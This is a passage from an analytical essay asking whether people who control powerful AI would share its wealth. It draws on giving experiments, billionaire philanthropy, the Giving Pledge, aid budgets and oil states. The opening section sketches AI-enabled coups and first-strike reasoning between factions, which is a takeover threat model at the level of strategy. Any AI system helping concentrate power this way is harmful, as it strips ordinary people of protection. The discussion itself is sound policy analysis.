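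Competition between suppliers would weaken this kind of control, since people cut off by one controller could turn to another. Anything that lets people hold out for a while, such as savings, stored food or land, would also weaken it. A single global supplier with perfect records would be most dangerous, even if its owner were kind at first, because a less kind successor would inherit the same hold over everyone. A ruler may also change while in power. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, although the size of their coalition matters more.

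### Why controllers might hold back, and why rivals might not let them

A controller who already has nearly everything he wants gains little from force, and using it carries risks beyond the expense of policing. He could lose his fortune or his life in a failed coup, and an attack on the public might give other controllers a reason to unite against him. Once he has jailed or killed his opponents, he has more to fear from losing power. He would also have to trust his AI systems with the means to overthrow a state. One participant in an online discussion of AI-enabled coups pointed out that the controller couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check during the coup.

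These are good reasons to expect restraint from a controller who feels safe, but they are much weaker for one who doesn't. Another participant, replying to the claim that rich factions would have little to gain from a coup, argued that such factions would seize power out of fear of what others would do with it. Factions now have to worry about popular revolt and workers sabotaging their supplies. AI would remove those dangers and make it easier to destroy an opponent. More factions would then believe, rightly or wrongly, that their survival depended on striking first.

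Even a controller who is already rich can have a reason to attack his rivals. Suppose that gaining more would add nothing to his happiness and he cares only about staying in control. If he attacks, he succeeds with probability *p*. If he waits, they overthrow him with probability *q*. He does better to attack whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *q*, his chance of staying in control if he waits. With a 70 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown, he waits. If he comes to believe that the chance of being overthrown is 40 per cent, he attacks.

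His rivals can make the same calculation about him. If he builds more automated weapons to protect himself, they will probably raise their own estimate of *q* and prepare too, which he will notice in turn. Controllers could try to break this cycle by letting one another inspect their forces, or by keeping forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Both measures would make waiting safer, but they would be difficult if a decisive advantage could come from new software, which is much harder to inspect than tanks.

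The balance of threats may also determine how rulers treat the public. Smith (2023) finds that governments become more or less accountable depending on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater danger to the leader. When both are dangerous, leaders have to gamble on which to fear more, and institutions become highly volatile. If AI made the masses harmless, leaders would have only the elites to fear.

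A seizure of power could leave ordinary people dependent on one controller instead of several, even if it wasn't aimed at them. A kind winner could then provide for everyone without losing ground to a rival, but he might not feel secure enough to do it straight away. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, leaders with the smallest coalitions were more than six times as likely to lose office in their first month as after five years. A new ruler in that position has strong reason to spend first on his supporters and his defences.

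## How people give when giving is cheap

How much a controller of powerful AI would give without pressure depends partly on how people ordinarily behave. Economists have measured something close to this by varying what it costs people to help a stranger and recording how much the stranger receives. Billionaires and rich countries can already help poor people at little cost to themselves, so their giving is a larger but less controlled test.

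### When the price of a gift falls

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. A token could be worth more to one of them than to the other, so the cost of giving varied between decisions. The students knew that the experimenters would pick one of their decisions at random and pay it out in money.

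When a token was worth the same to both students, givers gave away 23 per cent of their tokens on average. When it was worth four times as much to the recipient, they gave away 37 per cent, and when it was worth a quarter as much, they gave away 8.5 per cent. Only the 34 students in the last session faced those two extreme prices. Cutting the price of a gift to a quarter gave recipients more than six times as much, because they got more tokens and each token was worth more.

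Some students kept everything, some always made the two payouts equal, and some gave each token to whoever would get more from it. About 43 per cent followed one of these rules exactly, and Andreoni and Miller matched the rest to the nearest rule. The last column of the table applies the exact rules to a price nobody tested.

| Rule | Followed it exactly | Exactly or most nearly | Gives up when a token is worth the same to both | When it is worth 4 times as much to the other | When it is worth 100 times as much |
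|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 47% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equalising | 14% | 30% | Half | A fifth | About 1% |
| Efficiency-minded | 6% | 22% | Any amount | Everything | Everything |

Making giving cheaper has the largest effect on people who are mostly but not entirely selfish. An equation that Andreoni and Miller fitted to these students implies that they would give away about 5 per cent of their tokens when a token was worth the same to giver and recipient, and about a third when it was worth four times as much to the recipient. This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that people don't have to be exceptionally selfless to give.

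The same equation predicts that these students would give away 99 per cent at the 100-fold price, which is hard to believe. Andreoni and Miller warn that their predictions may be less reliable outside the prices they tested, and that someone who looks perfectly selfish at those prices might give at others. So the most selfish quarter might give if giving were cheap enough, but nothing in the experiment indicates that they would.

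Each giver also had only one recipient. An equaliser who can make one stranger as rich as himself for 1 per cent of his tokens would have to give up 91 per cent to do the same for 1,000 strangers at the same exchange rate. A controller would face billions of strangers, and the experiment didn't test whether people who share equally with one person would try to share equally with many.

Some critics fear that controllers would want other people to be poor. Andreoni and Miller tested for something like this with 34 students. They fixed how tokens were divided between each student and another, and let the student choose what every token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. A lower value left both with less money. Eight of the 34 lowered it at least once, and they did so about four times as often when the other student was getting much more than they were. This kind of envy comes mostly from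 people who are behind, which is mildly reassuring about people who are far ahead. That reassurance is limited because a student who gets a few dollars more than a stranger has no rank to defend afterwards.

People also give less when nobody can see what they do. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites a review of 616 versions of this kind of game, in which people gave away 28 per cent on average and about 64 per cent gave something. In two experiments with stricter anonymity, cited by Andreoni and Miller, average gifts were 9 and 15 per cent. Some of the generosity therefore probably comes from concern for appearances, and it might fade in a controller who no longer cared what the public thought of him.

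### Whether richer people give differently

Students don't control powerful AI, so it matters whether people closer to power behave differently. Ray Fisman and three colleagues ran a similar game in 2007, 2010 and 2013 with 208 students at Yale Law School, whose graduates often become judges, politicians and partners in rich firms. Each dollar a student gave up delivered between 10 cents and $10 to the recipient. Fisman said in Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* that more than 30 per cent of the Yale students kept nearly everything in every decision, compared with roughly 15 per cent of a broad sample of Americans.

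Almost 80 per cent of the Yale students put efficiency, meaning the total payout, ahead of equality, compared with just under half of the broad sample, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). The preference was common even though more than nine in ten of the students called themselves Democrats. Fisman offers it as a reason why American politicians have done little about inequality.

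The finding is somewhat encouraging when giving is cheap. Someone who puts efficiency first will refuse to give up a dollar so that someone else can have 10 cents, but will happily give it up so that someone else can have $10. If AI makes a controller's dollar do much more for other people than for him, a controller who puts efficiency first should give more than one who puts equality first. The danger is that he will compare giving the money away with reinvesting it. If returns stay very high, efficiency gives him a reason to put off giving every year.

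Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy gave millionaires €100 each and let them pass on as much as they liked to someone on a low income. The millionaires gave away €71.40 on average, and 45.6 per cent gave the whole sum, the University of Toronto reported. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to the scale on which the optimists rely, because €100 is at most a ten-thousandth of a millionaire's wealth. The result is encouraging, but more than half of the millionaires kept some of the money, though it can hardly have made any difference to them. The researchers had also just given them the money and invited them to share it, which is different from giving away one's own €100 unprompted.

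In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop deliberately delivered letters to the wrong address to see what people do when they don't know anyone is watching. They chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had about €2.5 million on average, some 90 times as much as the poor ones. Each envelope was thin enough to show a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, and either a banknote or a card of the same value that only the grandson could cash.

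Rich households returned 81 per cent of the letters and poor households 38 per cent. Both returned fewer envelopes when there was cash inside, but the drop was much larger among the poor, from 48 to 28 per cent, than among the rich, from 86 to 77 per cent. Poor households also returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, while rich households did not. After adjusting for payday and distance to the nearest mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found the rich 31 percentage points more likely to return a letter with a card. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, an earlier version of the work, had concluded that rich and poor were equally kind after accounting for the strain of poverty and poor people's greater need for the money.

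On either reading, wealth doesn't seem to have made these people less decent, and comfort may have made a small kindness easier. But reposting a letter takes about three minutes, and the money inside belonged to someone else, so the experiment measures honesty and tidiness at least as much as generosity. Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether richer people are kinder in general. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* cites influential experiments in which people of higher social class gave less, and others that found the reverse. It suggests that national customs, the kind of help involved and concern for reputation may explain part of the conflict.

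### What tax relief does to donations

Outside the laboratory, tax relief lowers the price of giving. If a donor can deduct a $100 gift from income taxed at 40 per cent, the gift costs him $60. Economists measure the response as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which gifts rise when their price falls by 1 per cent. Estimates from tax records range from well below one to somewhat above it. They differ partly because donors bring gifts forward or put them off when they expect the rules to change, which can make a shift in timing look like a change in generosity.

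When the price of giving falls a long way, it matters a great deal whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Suppose giving becomes 100 times cheaper and the elasticity stays constant. At an elasticity of 1, donors spend the same as before and recipients get 100 times as much. At 0.5, donors cut their spending to a tenth, so recipients get only 10 times as much. At 1.5, donors spend 10 times as much and recipients get 1,000 times as much. The students' response to a fourfold fall in price implies an elasticity of about 1.3.

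Recipients gain in all three cases. They would gain little or nothing from cheaper giving only if the elasticity dropped close to zero, as it would for a donor who gives just enough to prevent starvation and then stops.

Giving already costs American billionaires little. *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a critical report from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, puts their tax saving at up to 74 cents for each dollar donated. At that rate, giving a dollar costs the donor 26 cents, almost exactly the lowest price that Andreoni and Miller tested. A law signed in July 2025 has since made large gifts somewhat more expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that it capped the deduction for the highest earners below their tax rate and raised the estate tax exemption to $15 million a person, so fewer families can reduce an estate tax bill by giving.

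### What the richest people give each year

The 50 largest American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, 35 per cent more than the year before but well below the $38.9 billion of 2021 (Chronicle of Philanthropy figures, quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Fortune (2025) put the combined wealth of the country's 1,135 billionaires at $5.7 trillion, so the gifts come to about 0.4 per cent of billionaires' wealth. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since billionaires outside the top 50 also give.

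Students at a similar price gave away 37 per cent. The difference between them and the billionaires is large enough to cast doubt on any prediction of how people will give from a fortune that is based on how students give in a classroom. The comparison is unfair in several ways, most obviously because the students were dividing a few dollars they had just received, while the billionaires could give again every year from fortunes they regard as their own.

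Giving by the rich also looks larger when compared with their gains than with their wealth. The 400 richest Americans became $1.2 trillion richer in a single year, according to *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*, a Forbes article reprinted by Graphic Online. The top donors' gifts equal about 2 per cent of that gain, and Americans as a whole give roughly the same share of their income to charity. The two groups overlap only partly, since just 19 of the 50 largest donors are among the 400 richest people (Fortune, 2026).

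If controllers received all the world's income after 100-fold growth and gave away 2 per cent of it, they would be giving twice today's entire world output. Even present habits of giving would then be enough if the money went to everyone, but at present it doesn't. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion in 2025, according to the annual Giving USA survey (Quartz, 2026), and much of this goes to churches, universities and hospitals at home. Usually only around a twentieth goes to international causes. A twentieth of 2 per cent is 0.1 per cent, which after 100-fold growth would give each person in the world only a tenth of today's average income.

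American charity has stayed near 2 per cent of national output for about half a century, while the country has grown much richer. This lends some support to one disputed point in the optimists' case, because it suggests that people as a group give a roughly constant share of their income rather than a fixed sum. But the figure covers the whole population, and most of the money comes from people who are far from being billionaires. The share given by the very richest has recently been falling. The 25 most generous Americans have given away $275 billion over their lifetimes, or 14 per cent of their fortunes, the lowest share since 2021, according to the newsletter Build with Bracket, which took its figures from Forbes.

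### What signers of the Giving Pledge have paid

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The organisation behind it doesn't police them, and no court will enforce the promise, so the Pledge is a fairly pure test of the signers' goodwill. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) reported that only 13 per cent of American billionaires had signed by 2025.

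The Institute for Policy Studies estimated that the 57 original American signers, counting each couple as one, had given $206 billion by 2025. Yet the 32 who were still billionaires had become 166 per cent richer since 2010 after inflation. Their wealth grew by nearly 7 per cent a year despite their giving, so they would have had to give away about another 7 per cent of it each year just to stop getting richer. Counting only the signers who remained billionaires exaggerates the growth. Seven others had dropped below a billion dollars, largely because they gave so much away.

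About $164 billion of the $206 billion, or 80 per cent, went to private foundations, which the donors often control. A gift to a foundation counts as a donation on the day it arrives, but a poor family benefits only when the foundation spends it. The 44 foundations set up by living original signers held $120 billion in 2023, and the typical one paid out 9.2 per cent that year, well above the legal minimum of 5 per cent. The $120 billion includes years of investment gains, so subtracting it from the gifts wouldn't show how much has been spent. But a large amount of money that already counts as given has yet to reach anybody.

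Estimates of giving depend on whether they count money that is still in a donor's own foundation. The Institute for Policy Studies credits John and Laura Arnold with giving away 62 per cent of their fortune, mostly to their own foundation, which makes them the only living original signers of the Giving Pledge to have kept it. Forbes counts money only when it leaves a donor's foundation, and puts them at 44 per cent. George Soros never signed the pledge but has given away 76 per cent of his wealth by Forbes' count, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026). By 2024, his foundations had distributed about $21 billion of the $32 billion he had committed.

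The signers' main defence is that they haven't broken any promise, since the Pledge lets them wait until they die. Taryn Jensen, who leads the organisation, told Angelo that many had already met their commitments and others were still working towards them. Shibu (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* that Buffett, who has given more than $60 billion, calls the Pledge "quite a success". Lake writes that a spokesperson also called the institute's report "misleading" for leaving out gifts to foundations. That complaint is inconsistent with the count of kept promises, which credited the Arnolds with such gifts.

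Waiting can also benefit the recipients, because a signer whose fortune grew by 166 per cent can give 2.7 times as much now as in 2010. The best evidence of whether signers will give comes from those who have died. The Institute for Policy Studies found that eight of 22 had given away half or more of their wealth, counting their wills. That number may rise, because some estates weren't settled. One man, the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion while he was alive. But people who need the money can't rely much on a promise that only about a third of signers had kept by the time they died.

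Enthusiasm for the Pledge has also declined. According to TechCrunch's *The billionaires made a promise*, 113 families signed in the first five years, 72 in the next five, and 43 in the five after that. Only four signed in 2024, though 14 did in 2025. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to take their names off. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) welcomed the departures, and Shibu describes a wider disagreement over whether billionaires do more good by giving or by building businesses. Someone who sincerely believes that building businesses does more good can keep all his money without thinking himself selfish. An owner of extremely productive AI would find this even easier to believe.

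### The cost of ending extreme poverty

Helping people in extreme poverty is already fairly cheap, and nobody can force those who could afford it to help. About 800 million people are extremely poor, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, measured by what $3 buys in the United States.

As a rough calculation, suppose the average poor person falls $1 a day short of the poverty line, and a dollar buys two and a half times as much in poor countries as in America. Raising everyone exactly to the line would then cost about $117 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of world output. In practice nobody knows each person's income well enough to do this. Paying each of them the full $3 a day would cost about $350 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of world output, plus the expense of finding people and getting the money to them.

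Rich countries' governments gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, or 0.33 per cent of their national income and about 0.2 per cent of the world's. That would more than cover the exact top-up, but aid also pays for refugees inside the donor countries, for allies at war and for many projects that are only loosely connected to the poorest people. Aid has been shrinking since then. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5 per cent of national income to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to pay for defence.

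American billionaires could also meet the cost. It would take between 2 and 6 per cent of their combined wealth every year, which is roughly an ordinary return on investment. They would get richer more slowly or stop getting richer, but they wouldn't become poor.

This record fits poorly with Alexander's expectation that the world will redistribute whatever share is needed, somewhere between 0.0001 and 1 per cent depending on growth. Ending extreme poverty would cost a share well inside that range, and people who could pay it choose not to. But the present cost is at least 1,000 times higher than the bottom of the range, and nobody has observed what people do when rescuing everyone costs a millionth of what they have. If the economy grew 100-fold while the number of poor people and the cost of helping each of them stayed the same, the total cost would fall to between 0.001 and 0.003 per cent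 of output. Even today's reduced aid budgets, kept at the same share of income, would cover that dozens of times over.

It is uncertain whether aid would remain the same share of donors' income as they grew richer. Rich countries gave about half a per cent of their income in 1960 and give a smaller share now, although their people have become several times richer. Aid still grew in absolute terms, which was better for recipients than a fixed sum would have been. But the share can drift downwards over decades, and the cuts since 2025 show how quickly it can fall when voters or leaders lose interest.

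Stinginess isn't the only reason extreme poverty persists. Many of the poorest people live in war zones or under governments that would steal the money, and some donors doubt that cash from abroad does lasting good. An AI controller with cheap drones and good records might overcome some of these obstacles. Voluntary foreign aid has saved many lives, for instance by paying for vaccines and HIV drugs for many millions of people, but it has fallen far short of providing for everyone.

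The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* finds little precedent for large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Countries that escaped poverty have mostly done so by selling the products of cheap labour. If AI made labour worthless, poor countries could no longer do this and would need gifts more.

A reader replied that even a small fraction of Western fortunes would be a very large amount by present standards, and that much of it would go into local industries. If a village received robots that could earn enough to buy more robots, one gift might free it from relying on the donor's continuing kindness. This would work only if the village also had land and energy for the robots, and something to sell that a richer owner's machines couldn't supply more cheaply.

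### What AI founders have promised

Several of the people most likely to control powerful AI have already promised to give. "Many people getting rich in AI have expressed interest in post-singularity charity", Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, meaning charity after AI has transformed the economy, and he gave Dario Amodei's pledge of a tenth as an example. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had since pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

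The larger promise, to keep the whole world at today's average income after 100-fold growth, would require the founders to own 1.25 per cent of everything instead of a tenth of one per cent. That is far more than any group of founders owns today, but it is a plausible holding for the owners of a leading AI company in a world that AI has made 100 times richer. The calculation treats the gift as a yearly payment out of income. If the founders instead handed over 80 per cent of their shares once, the recipients could live on the returns only as long as whoever held the shares chose to pay them out.

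Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have signed the Giving Pledge, according to TechCrunch. Zuckerberg signed with his wife, Priscilla Chan, in its first year, and by 2025 their wealth had grown more than 40-fold. Musk's commitment looks less firm. Peter Thiel warned him that Bill Gates would give his money to "left-wing nonprofits". Musk asked whether he was supposed to give it to his children instead, then agreed that giving it to Gates would be much worse, according to Thiel's account in Fortune (2025).

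It is far less clear how much these founders have given than how much they have promised. The Institute for Policy Studies' detailed count covers people who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei's essay describes pledges but doesn't list payments. Most of a founder's wealth is also in shares of his own company, which can be hard to sell while the company is private. He can transfer them to a foundation at any time, but if he gives up the votes with the shares, he loses some of his say over what the company's AI does. A founder who thinks his own influence keeps the technology safe would therefore have a sincere reason to put off his largest gift, and that reason would seem stronger to him as the technology became more powerful.

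## What states with oil income did for their people

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, not from taxing its people's work. It is a closer comparison for a world without wages than billionaires' gifts are, because most people who receive those gifts have other income. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, brings in most of the Saudi government's revenue with about 70,000 employees, in a country of 35 million. The few people who run such a state can largely decide what everyone else receives.

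Both sides of the debate compare AI to oil. Drago and Laine treat the comparison as a warning, but the best future Laine could imagine in his 2024 essay was an unequal and "much richer Norway" with AI in place of oil. Alexander quotes the passage in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

Oil states differ from a world of labour-replacing AI in two ways, which have opposite implications for how its controllers would treat people. First, oil states still need engineers, builders, soldiers, foreign customers and often foreign protectors. Kuwait is independent today because an American-led coalition drove out Iraq's army in 1991. Controllers of powerful AI would need people less, so they might treat them worse than oil rulers do. Second, oil states are far poorer than the world the optimists describe. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* reaches $1.6 million a year, about 35 times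 what Kuwait's government earns from oil for each citizen. If rulers become more generous as giving costs them a smaller share of their wealth, AI controllers might treat people better.

### Four places with oil

The figures below are rough and come from different years. Those for Equatorial Guinea date from its oil boom.

| Place | Government's oil income per year | What people receive | Political rights |
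|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $12,000 per resident (2024) | Public services, with about $7,000 per resident coming from oil money (2024) | Democracy since before oil |
| Alaska | $4,000 per resident (2024) | A cash dividend: $1,702 in 2024, $1,000 in 2025 | Democracy since before oil |
| Kuwait | $45,000 per citizen, or $14,000 per resident (2023–24) | For citizens, state jobs, free medical care, housing loans and cheap electricity | Parliament suspended since 2024; foreigners have never had a vote |
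| Equatorial Guinea | $3,500 per resident (average for 2009–13) | Health and education worth about $200 per resident (2011) | The same president since 1979 |

Equatorial Guinea's government had about as much oil money per person as Alaska's but did far less for its people, so the amount of money can't explain the difference.

When Norway struck oil in 1969, its governments had been answerable to parliament since 1884 and all adults had had the vote since 1913. The state takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and saves much of the money in a fund, which was worth about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2024, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Under a guideline from 2001, governments spend only what they expect the fund to earn, now 3 per cent a year on average. Norwegians are protected by their power to vote out a government that misuses the fund. None of them owns a share of it or could sue for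 one.

Oil money pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Norwegian state's budget, and ordinary taxes pay for most of the rest. By the strict definition, Norway isn't a rentier state, because its government has always needed its people's labour.

Alaska is the better test of a payment promised by law. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund, and politicians can't spend the fund's principal. Nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend since 1982, and a statute sets a formula for the dividend based on about half of the fund's recent earnings. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the government could use some of those earnings, and 83 per cent said no.

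Then oil prices collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the formula didn't oblige the state to pay. The legislature has chosen the amount each year since. The $1,000 it paid in 2025 was the same dollar amount as the first dividend in 1982 but bought less than a third as much. The formula would have given each person over $3,000.

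The constitution protected the principal, which is still there at about $80 billion, but only a statute protected the dividend, and the state cut it the first time money ran really short. The legislature spent much of the difference on schools and other services that Alaskans use, so it would be unfair to call the cut neglect. Alaskans could also have elected people to restore the full payment, and in 2018 they chose a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to do so. But paying it would have meant deep cuts to services or bringing back the state income tax, which Alaska had abolished in 1980, and the legislature refused. AI might produce enough money to avoid that choice, but a dividend protected only by an ordinary statute would be just as easy to cut.

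### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kuwait's citizens have done very well from oil. Most employed citizens work for the state, and no citizen pays income tax. One reason is that there are only about 1.5 million citizens. Another is that the ruling family has repeatedly needed their support. Before oil, the family lived partly on money from merchants. In 1962, a year after Iraq claimed the country, it accepted a constitution with an elected parliament, though it later suspended the parliament twice. When Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled rulers met leading Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the constitution. After returning home, they held elections in 1992.

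In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaitis. Officials promised many of these women that they would keep their benefits. If officials keep that promise, the women will receive the same money as before, but without the legal status that entitled them to it.

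Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's residents and nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's. A sponsorship system has traditionally tied their right to stay to an employer. Qatar has had a minimum wage of about $275 a month since 2021, and employers must also provide food and housing or an allowance for them. Doubling that wage for two million workers would cost at most $6.6 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of Qatar's output. That is more than the tiny shares the optimists rely on, but Qatar's rulers could easily afford it.

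The Gulf states can reasonably say in their defence that migrants come because they can earn several times what they would at home, and that no Western democracy admits nearly as many poor foreigners relative to its population. A worker who sends money back to Nepal may do more for his village than foreign aid does. But he gets that money only by working, and he can stay only as long as his employer and the government want him there. After the war of 1990–91, Kuwait forced out or refused to readmit most of its roughly 400,000 Palestinian residents because their leaders had sided with Iraq. If machines could do the migrants' work, the Gulf states would have little reason to admit migrants.

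Gulf citizens have mostly been content to reserve the oil money for themselves, though they see migrants every day in their kitchens and on their building sites. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by optimists, that those who control AI will share its benefits because they won't be able to bear seeing people suffer nearby. Norway and Alaska share more widely with people who live there legally, but they also control who may come. Norway, one of the world's most generous aid donors, gives foreigners about 1 per cent of its national income.

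### When the ruler didn't need the public

Equatorial Guinea had only about a million people when its oil boom peaked, fewer than Kuwait has citizens. Both populations were small enough that rulers could afford to share oil income generously, but only Kuwait's rulers did so.

President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea seized power from his uncle in 1979, sixteen years before Mobil found the country's first large oil field. The uncle's regime had killed or driven abroad perhaps a third of the population, including most educated people. When the oil money arrived, the country had no parties, unions or merchants strong enough to bargain with the president. The oil money meant he did not need his people's taxes, and because Moroccan soldiers guarded him for many years, he did not need much military service from them either.

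Equatorial Guinea's output per person was nearly $20,000 in 2008, yet a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the population below the national poverty line. The government spent most of its budget on construction, which gives officials valuable contracts to award. In 2011 it spent about $140 million on education and $92 million on health. Doubling both would have taken around 6 per cent of its oil revenue. A French court later convicted President Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzlement and confiscated his mansion in Paris.

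This fits selectorate theory, because Obiang needed very few supporters, but it also fits the simpler explanation that he is greedier than the emirs of Kuwait. Abu Dhabi offers some evidence that a ruler's own wishes matter. It began exporting oil in 1962 under Sheikh Shakhbut, who was reluctant to spend the money. In 1966 his family, with British support, replaced him with his brother Zayed, who quickly built houses, schools and hospitals and handed out cash. The oil and the population were the same, and there had been no popular revolt. But Shakhbut's relatives and the British could remove him, and people who depend on the controller of a powerful AI might have nobody who can remove that controller.

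### What Gulf rulers paid for in 2011

As the uprisings of 2011 increased the danger to Gulf rulers, several of them promised their people new benefits. Tunisia's president fled on 14 January. Three days later Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, to every citizen, along with free basic food for 14 months. Bahrain's king promised each family about $2,650 on 11 February, three days before a planned protest. In Oman, after police killed a demonstrator in late February, the sultan promised 50,000 jobs and an unemployment benefit of about $390 a month.

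Saudi Arabia spent by far the most. King Abdullah announced about $37 billion in February and another $93 billion in March, together nearly $7,000 per citizen, though the government would spread it over several years. The money was for housing, bonuses, unemployment benefits and a higher minimum wage for state employees. It also paid for 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

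The rulers most likely gave most of this money in response to the danger of revolution. Saudis weren't suddenly poorer in early 2011, so greater need can't explain the timing. Higher oil prices explain some of it. A barrel averaged about $80 in 2010 and $110 in 2011, so the rulers had more to give. Kuwait was also marking fifty years of independence and twenty years since its liberation. But neither oil prices nor the anniversaries explain why so many governments announced gifts within two months of the first revolution, or why the Saudi package included so many police jobs.

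Qatar fits this explanation less well. It had almost no protests, yet in September it raised the basic pay and pensions of civilian state employees by 60 per cent, and those of military officers by more. The government may have been guarding against future unrest, trying to match what neighbouring states were giving, or simply being generous because it had more gas revenue than it could easily use.

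Giving people money also failed to keep the peace in Bahrain, where oil income is smaller and the Sunni ruling family has a history of keeping the Shia majority out of the army. Large protests began on 14 February despite the king's gift. A month later, troops arrived from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and the government put down the protests by force. The king could rule without his subjects' consent because he had soldiers who didn't come from among them.

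Many payments continued after the danger to rulers had passed, because the rulers had turned them into salaries. People come to count on a regular payment, and taking it away creates a new danger. The Saudi government cut state employees' allowances in September 2016, after oil prices had fallen, but restored them seven months later amid discontent and online calls for protest. This protects people only while their anger can still frighten the government.

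### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Political scientists have mostly studied whether oil prevents countries from becoming democracies, which is a narrower question than how generous their rulers are. The two are related because people who can't replace their rulers have to rely much more on their goodwill. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer. He reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008.

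Such comparisons are limited because Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Their statistical models removed fixed differences between countries and changes that affected the whole world in a given year. If oil sustains autocracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as its oil income rises. In their main model, covering 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries one at a time. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of them and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

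Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of it came from years when autocrats received too little oil money for it to have strengthened them much. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments forced the companies to accept new contracts or seized their assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

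The rates at which countries became democratic fit this account. From 1940 to 1980, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was about 1.7 per cent with or without oil. From 1981 to 2002, it was 3.7 per cent for countries without much oil and 1.6 per cent for those producing at least $100 worth per person. At those rates, a country's chance of at least one transition over the 22 years was 56 per cent without much oil and 29 per cent with it. Among countries producing more than $500 worth per person, the yearly chance was 0.7 per cent.

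Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 countries. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster. The oil states' progress doesn't show that oil did no harm, because a study of only countries with oil can't show what would have happened to them without it.

This reply is persuasive but leaves some doubt. Andersen and Ross looked for a break in the data after finding no effect over the full period. In the yearly model, oil's overall effect after the break is clearly negative only if they place the break in 1982 or later, although seizures of oil companies' assets peaked between 1973 and 1976. They suggest that oil money mattered most when a wave of democratisation reached other autocracies in the 1980s, but admit they can't prove it. The estimated effect is also modest. With a break in 1980, an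 extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, it lowers the score by 4.7 points.

Ross points out that companies prefer to invest in stable democracies, which have had about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as poorer countries. This should make the link between oil and autocracy look weaker than it is, so there is less reason to worry that the link arises because autocracies search harder for oil.

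Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions and institutions. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, found that the link it measured depends on which other factors the analysis includes. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that scholars have mistaken the consequences of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. This is hard to rule out because many of the richest oil autocracies are in that region.

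Oil has probably helped many autocrats stay in power since about 1980, though perhaps mostly in one part of the world. Such rulers aren't necessarily stingy. The statistics count both Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea as oil-rich autocracies, and people live very differently in the two countries. The findings suggest that a government with its own income can more easily refuse to share power, which leaves its people dependent on whatever kind of ruler they have.

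### How much Norway proves

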